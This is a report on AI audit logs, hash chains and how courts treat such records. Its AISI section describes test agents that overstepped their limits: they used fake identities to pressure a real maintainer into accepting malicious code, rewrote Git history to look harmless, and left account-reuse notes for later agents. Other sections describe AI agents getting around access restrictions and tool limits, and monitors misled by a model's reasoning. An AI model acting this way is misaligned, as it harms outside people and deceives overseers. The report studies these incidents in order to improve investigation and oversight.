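In Janssen's example of an information barrier, one agent is allowed to read confidential deal documents and another is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The firm has a problem only if a message contains information from the documents, and a list of permitted actions doesn't show where the message's content came from.

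Janssen concludes that a record needs labels connecting events to legal categories, such as "protected data", and links between events, such as "this message drew on that document". The flood dispute raises the similar question of whether the assistant based its answer on the customer's own policy. The log can show this only if the entry identifies the policy each retrieved passage came from and links the passages to the answer.

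The argument is nearly true by definition, because Janssen assumes a log without labels or links and then shows that it can't answer questions that need them. Janssen acknowledges that the point would be trivial if companies' logs already contain this information. A planned experiment would give the same cases to three panels of experts, one with a bare log, one with a log that includes links, and one with a log that includes links and labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations between events, Janssen would count the argument as false or trivial. The experiment has no published results yet.

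Even a record with both features can be false or incomplete. Links can also disappear when software summarises earlier work, or when a person reads something on one screen and types it into another.

### Connecting an answer to an approval

To find who was responsible, an investigator has to connect a technical event to somebody's decision. Ojewale and colleagues propose storing both in the same log. Besides entries for training, testing and release, it would contain three kinds of decision:

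- approvals, such as permission to release a version to customers
- waivers, which allow an exception to a normal rule for a limited time or purpose
- attestations, which are statements such as "we have completed the tests"

Each decision entry records who made the decision, the reason, any conditions, and references to supporting documents. It uses the same model and deployment identifiers as the technical entries. In the example of the bank whose assistant recommended an unsuitable mortgage, investigators could list every entry for that deployment around the date of the complaint. These would show the test results at the time of approval, the groups of customers who had access, the instructions in force, and who had authorised each step. Investigators would still have to interview staff to learn why the assistant gave that advice.

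The insurer could use such entries in the same way. Suppose a manager approved the new instructions of 1 March only for questions about how to file a claim, but they also went live for questions about what policies cover. The log would show that the release went beyond the approval, and the investigator would then look for whoever extended it.

Ojewale and colleagues also suggest that stricter versions of the format could require an approval entry before any release entry. A missing approval would then appear in the log as a rule violation, so an investigator wouldn't have to guess whether someone had approved the release by phone.

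These entries are only as accurate as what people type into them. In the researchers' prototype, a staff member enters the owner and the reason at a prompt. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that anyone approving an agent's action provide a digital signature tied to that action, so that nobody can add a colleague's name afterwards. The signature still wouldn't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

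### An AI agent that attacked a real software project

On 28 July 2026 the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's account of the incident (2026), staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then used software and expert readers to search the transcripts, which record what each agent wrote and did.

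AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the agent created fake identities to press a software project's maintainer into accepting its code, and the maintainer refused. Investigators also had to read the records of different runs together, because one agent had left public messages on GitHub, a website where developers share code, explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

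The agents' instructions and permissions explained part of what happened. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people online. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. It admits it should have reconsidered the internet access sooner as models improved. Investigators learned this from prompts, settings and staff decisions, and a hash chain would have added little to that evidence.

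In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used the transcripts to study why the model acted as it did. The transcripts included its written reasoning, which the Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out. Mythos 5 had often stated, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human developers use such files too.

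The researchers then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and had the model continue in a simulation without internet access. With 16 such additions, it attacked in every sample, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

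The transcript alone would have suggested that the model attacked because it thought nobody real was involved. The experiment casts doubt on that explanation, but running it required a detailed transcript and access to the same model. An insurer whose supplier had withdrawn the model since March couldn't repeat the experiment.

AISI held the transcripts. It agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers at each organisation could read them in full and that a larger group could read versions without sensitive details. It is also sharing them with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for review.

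In the incident AISI describes, the agent edited its earlier activity in the public record on GitHub to look harmless after someone there challenged the malicious code. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent rewrote Git history. Git, which GitHub uses to track changes, is a kind of hash chain, so someone who controls the copy can rebuild it. AISI's investigators had their own transcripts of the agent's actions, so they didn't have to rely on the edited version.

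The main difficulty was that AISI had no system for monitoring this kind of test while it ran, and nobody was reading the transcripts as the agents produced them. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring raised an alert. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

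### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic also had transcripts of its own incidents, but took months to discover some of the incidents. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems in three incidents during its cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

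According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It had used an AI agent to search for tests with possible internet access, but the search missed some. Anthropic discovered this in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missed tests included a fourth incident, from January.

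The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. Anthropic attributes the late discovery to the limits of its first search, which sealing the transcripts wouldn't have fixed.

An AI model that checks another's transcripts can be misled by the reasoning in them. Järviniemi and colleagues, citing Anthropic's earlier analysis, report that the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified its actions.

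A separate review in October covered less serious behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

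Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House, and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

The websites' owners may have records of the same actions, but a submitted form does not necessarily show that an AI system sent it. Anthropic's transcripts show which actions Claude took, so the company was better placed to find such cases, whether or not the transcripts were sealed.

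A seal would help more with checking Anthropic's account of its own search. The company chose which transcripts to scan and reported the result, and it withheld the names of the websites' owners, partly at their request. Those owners can compare the account with their server logs, but the public can't. If Anthropic regularly gave METR a checkpoint with the number of transcripts it held, METR could later tell whether any had disappeared before the review. METR would still have to read the transcripts or trust the software that reads them.

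## What is a sealed record worth in a lawsuit?

A court has to decide the case, whereas an auditor can answer "undecidable". If the flood customer sues, each side will offer its own record of the conversation, and the court will have to decide whether to admit a record as evidence, whether to believe it, and whether it makes the insurer legally responsible. A seal makes little difference to admission, because courts often admit weak records. It can make a large difference to whether the court believes the record, but it has little bearing on responsibility.

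### Admission in US courts

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers a record to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim. The customer could do this by testifying that the screenshot shows what was on the screen, and an insurer's engineer could do it by explaining how the logging software works. The judge could then admit both records and leave the jury to choose between them.

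The rules on originals also help the customer. For electronic data, any printout that accurately reflects the information counts as an original. If the insurer controls the log, knows that its content is in dispute and fails to produce it at trial, the customer can use other evidence, such as testimony, to prove what the answer was.

Bringing a witness to court just to vouch for a computer record is expensive. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, where prosecutors wanted to use a web page saved by the Internet Archive. The judge would admit it only if the archive's records custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to testify. Since December 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace such a witness in two situations:

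- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system. The certificate has to show that the system produces an accurate result.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The certificate typically states that the copy and the original have the same hash.

The side offering the record has to give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. If the other side raises a genuine dispute, the witness may still have to appear.

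If the insurer copies its log in October for the trial, a Rule 902(14) certificate based on matching hashes shows only that the copy matches the log as it stood in October. To rule out an earlier edit, the insurer still needs a checkpoint or timestamp from March and someone who can explain it. The federal rules give hash chains and timestamps no special weight. Under Vermont law, courts presume that a properly certified blockchain record is authentic and correctly dated, but not that its contents are true.

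An unsealed log is also hard to keep out of court. According to *How Two New Rules*, the mere possibility of tampering is not a sufficient objection to electronic evidence. The customer would need credible grounds for suspicion, such as a screenshot showing a different answer.

In law, hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Dai and colleagues used the word for a log that only its writer vouches for, but US courts generally don't treat purely machine-generated information as hearsay, because a machine is not a person making a statement. A note typed by the insurer's staff would be hearsay, but a court could still admit it under an exception for routine business records, unless the customer showed that its source or the way staff prepared it made it untrustworthy.

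A related exception lets a company that regularly records a certain kind of event offer the absence of a record as evidence that the event didn't happen. If the insurer's log had no entry for the conversation of 3 March, the insurer could argue that the conversation never took place. The customer could answer with evidence that the software sometimes loses entries, as the research harness SWE-agent did.

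### Stalled US rules on AI evidence

US judges have considered rules written specifically for AI. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes concerns that AI analysis may be unreliable in ways that are hard to detect and that fake evidence may pass as genuine.

The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert witness, if the output would count as expert testimony coming from a person. After public comments, the committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. It did not recommend adopting the rule and planned further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium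 for October 2026 on whether this rule and a draft Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence are needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Rule 707 would probably not affect the answer about flood damage. Neither side would offer the answer as expert opinion on the policy, since the dispute is about whether the assistant gave it. The rule could apply if the insurer had another AI system examine the log and offered that system's conclusion that nobody had altered the entry.

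The draft on fabricated evidence is more relevant. An insurer that called the screenshot an AI fake would first have to present evidence of this. The customer would then have to show that the screenshot was more likely genuine than not, and a signed receipt or timestamp from March would be strong support.

Another proposal is to repeal the part of Rule 901 that lets a party authenticate a record by showing that its system produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that the provision confuses authenticity with reliability. The insurer's entry could be an authentic product of its logging software and still be wrong.

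### Presumptions in EU law

Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic signatures and related services, a court may not reject a timestamp or an electronic ledger only because it is electronic or doesn't meet the highest standard, called "qualified". National authorities supervise the providers of qualified services. Courts presume certain facts about qualified records, so whoever disputes those facts has to produce evidence against them.

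| Qualified service | What a court presumes | What this would mean in the flood dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic seal, the equivalent of a company stamp | The data is intact and comes from the stated source | The insurer could not easily disown an answer it had sealed |
| Timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data is intact | The entry already existed in March |
| Registered delivery | The named sender sent the data, the named recipient received it, and the times are accurate | The customer received this exact text |
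| Archive | The data is intact and its origin is correct for the whole storage period | Nobody has changed the entry since the archive received it |
| Ledger | The records are intact and in the right order | Nobody has changed or reordered the entries |

Registered delivery provides the broadest evidence because it also covers receipt, which a timestamp can't show. The service has to identify the recipient before delivery, which is impractical for an anonymous chat but possible for a customer who has logged in. An insurer could use registered delivery to send the customer a transcript after each conversation.

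The EU added the rules on ledgers in 2024. One or more qualified providers must create and manage a qualified ledger, which rules out Bitcoin and Ethereum in their ordinary form. A court could still admit an anchor on either blockchain, but the insurer would have to convince it that the anchor was reliable. Before this change, Sorge and Leicht (2022) argued that qualified timestamps offer more legal certainty than a blockchain alone and that the two can be combined. The European Commission describes a ledger as a sequence of records that ensures their integrity and order, so an ordinary hash chain could qualify if a qualified provider ran it and met the other requirements. In April 2026 the standards body CEN (2026) published a technical specification for such services, covering both centralised and distributed ledgers.

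None of these presumptions covers whether an entry is true. A court would presume that a false entry with a qualified timestamp was intact and correctly dated, and the customer would have to challenge its content with other evidence.

### Blockchain evidence in China

Chinese courts have dealt with this difference between whether a record is true and whether it was later changed. In June 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes, decided a case in which the media company Huatai Yimei accused another company, Daotong, of publishing an article without permission. An outside evidence service used by Huatai Yimei had automatically saved a screenshot and the source code of Daotong's web page, then stored a hash of the files on two blockchains, one of them Bitcoin.

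The court accepted the files only after checking that the service was independent of both companies, that its way of capturing the page was reliable, and that the files still matched the hash on the blockchain. It then found that Daotong had infringed copyright and ordered it to pay 4,000 yuan, about $600.

Three months later, China's Supreme People's Court told the country's internet courts to accept electronic data whose authenticity a party could prove with electronic signatures, trusted timestamps, hash checks or blockchains. Under its 2021 rules on online litigation, if data matches its record on a blockchain, a court can find that nobody has altered it since it was stored, unless other evidence shows otherwise. If the opponent gives evidence or reasons to doubt that the data was authentic before it was stored, the court examines how it was created and stored. If the opponent challenges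 the blockchain record itself, the court can also consider whether the party offering it has ties to the storage service.

Under these rules, an insurer that used an independent service on 3 March would have strong evidence that the entry had not changed since, while one that ran its own blockchain would have a weaker case. Either way, the customer could still argue that the software had stored the wrong answer.

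### When courts believed a faulty computer

The UK Post Office scandal shows the harm that can result when courts skip that argument. From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office made the subpostmasters who ran the branches repay it, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, most of which the Post Office brought itself.

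Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster, disputed a shortfall of about £25,000. In 2007 a High Court judge accepted Horizon's figures and found him liable. Legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that errors in Horizon had created false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch transaction data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds more.

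Fujitsu's witness statements described checksums, similar to hashes, that protected Horizon's archived transaction data. The checksums could show that the data had not changed since it entered the archive, but not that Horizon had recorded the right amounts or that nobody had inserted a transaction before archiving. A court could similarly mistake the seal on an AI log for proof that the whole system worked.

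The law also made Horizon difficult to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence of Horizon's faults, and the Post Office repeatedly failed to disclose it.

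In January 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed to separate software-generated evidence from routine digital material, such as text messages and photographs, so that a reform would not require an expert for every routine item.

The flood customer should therefore ask for the entry of 3 March and also for records of known faults, software updates and complaints from other customers. These could show whether the assistant's log sometimes differed from what the assistant displayed. A hash chain can't replace these records, but sealing them too would make it harder for the insurer to remove a damaging one.

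### From the record to responsibility

Even if the court believes the screenshot, the customer has to show that the insurer is legally responsible for the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

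Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer contained a link to the page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. Log entries should include any links and warnings the customer saw, since a court may have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on the answer.

Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, gave inaccurate information without taking reasonable care, and caused a loss because the customer reasonably relied on that information. The tribunal awarded $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

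If a court applied the same test to the flood dispute, a sealed log could prove only part of the claim. It could show what the assistant answered, and it might show carelessness if the insurer had released the instructions of 1 March without testing them. It could not show what the customer would have done if the answer had been correct. If the customer got a flood cover quote from another company in February and turned it down after the chat, the wrong answer probably caused the loss. A customer who would never have bought flood cover might recover little or nothing. The insurer could also argue that the written policy overrides anything the assistant said.

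Other kinds of responsibility also depend on facts outside the log. Janssen points out that a log could meet the EU AI Act's recording duty without showing that a person was able to step in, which matters for the Act's separate human oversight requirement.

### How EU law can force a company to disclose its logs

In the examples so far, both sides had a record to offer. A customer without a screenshot depends on the insurer's log, and injured people are often in the same position. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives some of them a way to get the records. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Some older summaries give 9 December, which was the date in the directive until a correction in May.

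The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A company that puts its own brand on an AI agent counts as its manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

Suppose an AI system that controls a home's heating switches the boiler off in January, and the pipes freeze and burst. The homeowner sues the manufacturer, and the case proceeds as follows:

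1. The homeowner presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as photographs of the pipes and a plumber's report.
2. At the homeowner's request, the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as the log of commands to the boiler. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
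4. The manufacturer can try to disprove this with other evidence.

The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. The law firm CMS says this may mean preparing a summary for the claimant, which an independent expert has usually done until now. It expects the pressure to tempt manufacturers into disclosing huge amounts of material. The power to demand a readable version matters because a homeowner would struggle to use a million raw log entries.

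A further rule helps the claimant if the manufacturer discloses everything but the system is too complex to understand. The court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The directive would not help the flood customer, because it covers only death and injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. The insurer's assistant did not cause the flood, and the directive does not cover a refused payment. The customer would have to rely on national contract or negligence law, and access to the log under those laws varies by country.

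The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault-based claims, including through access to evidence about high-risk systems, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Lawmakers are now divided over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

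### What happens in the United States when a record is lost

US federal courts punish the loss of electronic evidence under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which was rewritten in 2015. The rule applies only if a party had a duty to keep the information for a lawsuit, the party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to protect it, and nobody can restore or replace it. That duty begins when a lawsuit has started or is reasonably foreseeable.

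If the loss harms the other side, the court can take measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The harshest penalties are to assume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must assume this, or decide the case against the party that lost the information. These penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. Allman (2024) describes this requirement as "specific intent". Some US courts had previously allowed juries to assume that lost information was unfavourable after mere carelessness.

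*Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article on the change, explains what counts as lost. The outcome of the flood dispute would depend on when and why the insurer deleted the entry.

| What the insurer does | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| Deletes the entry in June on its usual 90-day schedule | No penalty, unless it already had reason to expect a lawsuit |
| Forgets to stop automatic deletion after the customer's lawyer writes in October | The court can repair the harm but can't impose the harshest penalties |
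| Deletes the entry in October to keep it from the customer | The court can assume that the entry read "covered", or decide the case for the customer |
| Deletes it in October for the same reason, but the model supplier has a copy | No penalty under this rule, because the information isn't lost, though other penalties may apply |

A hash chain that records erasures would help the court tell these situations apart. Breaking a separate legal duty to keep a record doesn't automatically lead to a penalty under Rule 37(e), but if the company knew about the duty and usually followed it, a court may infer that the deletion was deliberate.

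The EU directive is stricter when a defendant refuses to disclose evidence, because a court can presume a defect without finding bad intent. But under the directive, defendants must disclose only evidence they still have, whereas the US rule directly addresses evidence they have destroyed.

### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. The driver of a Tesla Model S was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

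Within minutes, the car sent video and sensor data from the crash to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. When the plaintiffs asked for the data, Tesla said it couldn't find it. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from a chip in the car's Autopilot computer. The recovered material reportedly included the file's hash and its location on Tesla's servers, and Tesla then found its own copy.

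At trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers used the data to reconstruct what Autopilot had detected before the crash, and accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The data could be used against Tesla because a second copy had survived outside the company's control. The plaintiffs had physical access to the car's chip, but the flood customer has no such access to the insurer's servers. An AI service that runs entirely in the cloud may leave the customer with nothing to recover, unless they have a receipt or a transcript.

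### Do these rules make companies log more or less?

Some legal rules favor companies that keep logs. A company accused of selling a defective product needs records to disprove a presumption against it. A US company can use a missing entry as evidence that an event didn't happen only if it regularly records such events. A log that outsiders can check is also more valuable to an honest company, because a court has more reason to believe the log when it supports the company's case.

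Other rules encourage companies to keep fewer records. A company can't disclose what it never recorded, and US courts don't punish routine deletion before a lawsuit is foreseeable. Stored conversations can also end up with an opponent's lawyers, as the orders to preserve and hand over ChatGPT logs showed. A company that expects its records to embarrass it therefore has reason to delete them early.

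The time limits increase this temptation. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and generally up to ten years after the product went on the market. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. A manufacturer could follow the Act and still have no logs left when most claims arrive. It would then lack the evidence to defend itself, but the claimant would have to prove a defect without the log.

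The directive does more to discourage a company from building a product that can't log at all. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The directive's preamble applies this rule to products that lack legally required logging functions. Once the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems begins to apply in December 2027, a manufacturer that left out the required logging could therefore face a presumption that its product was defective.
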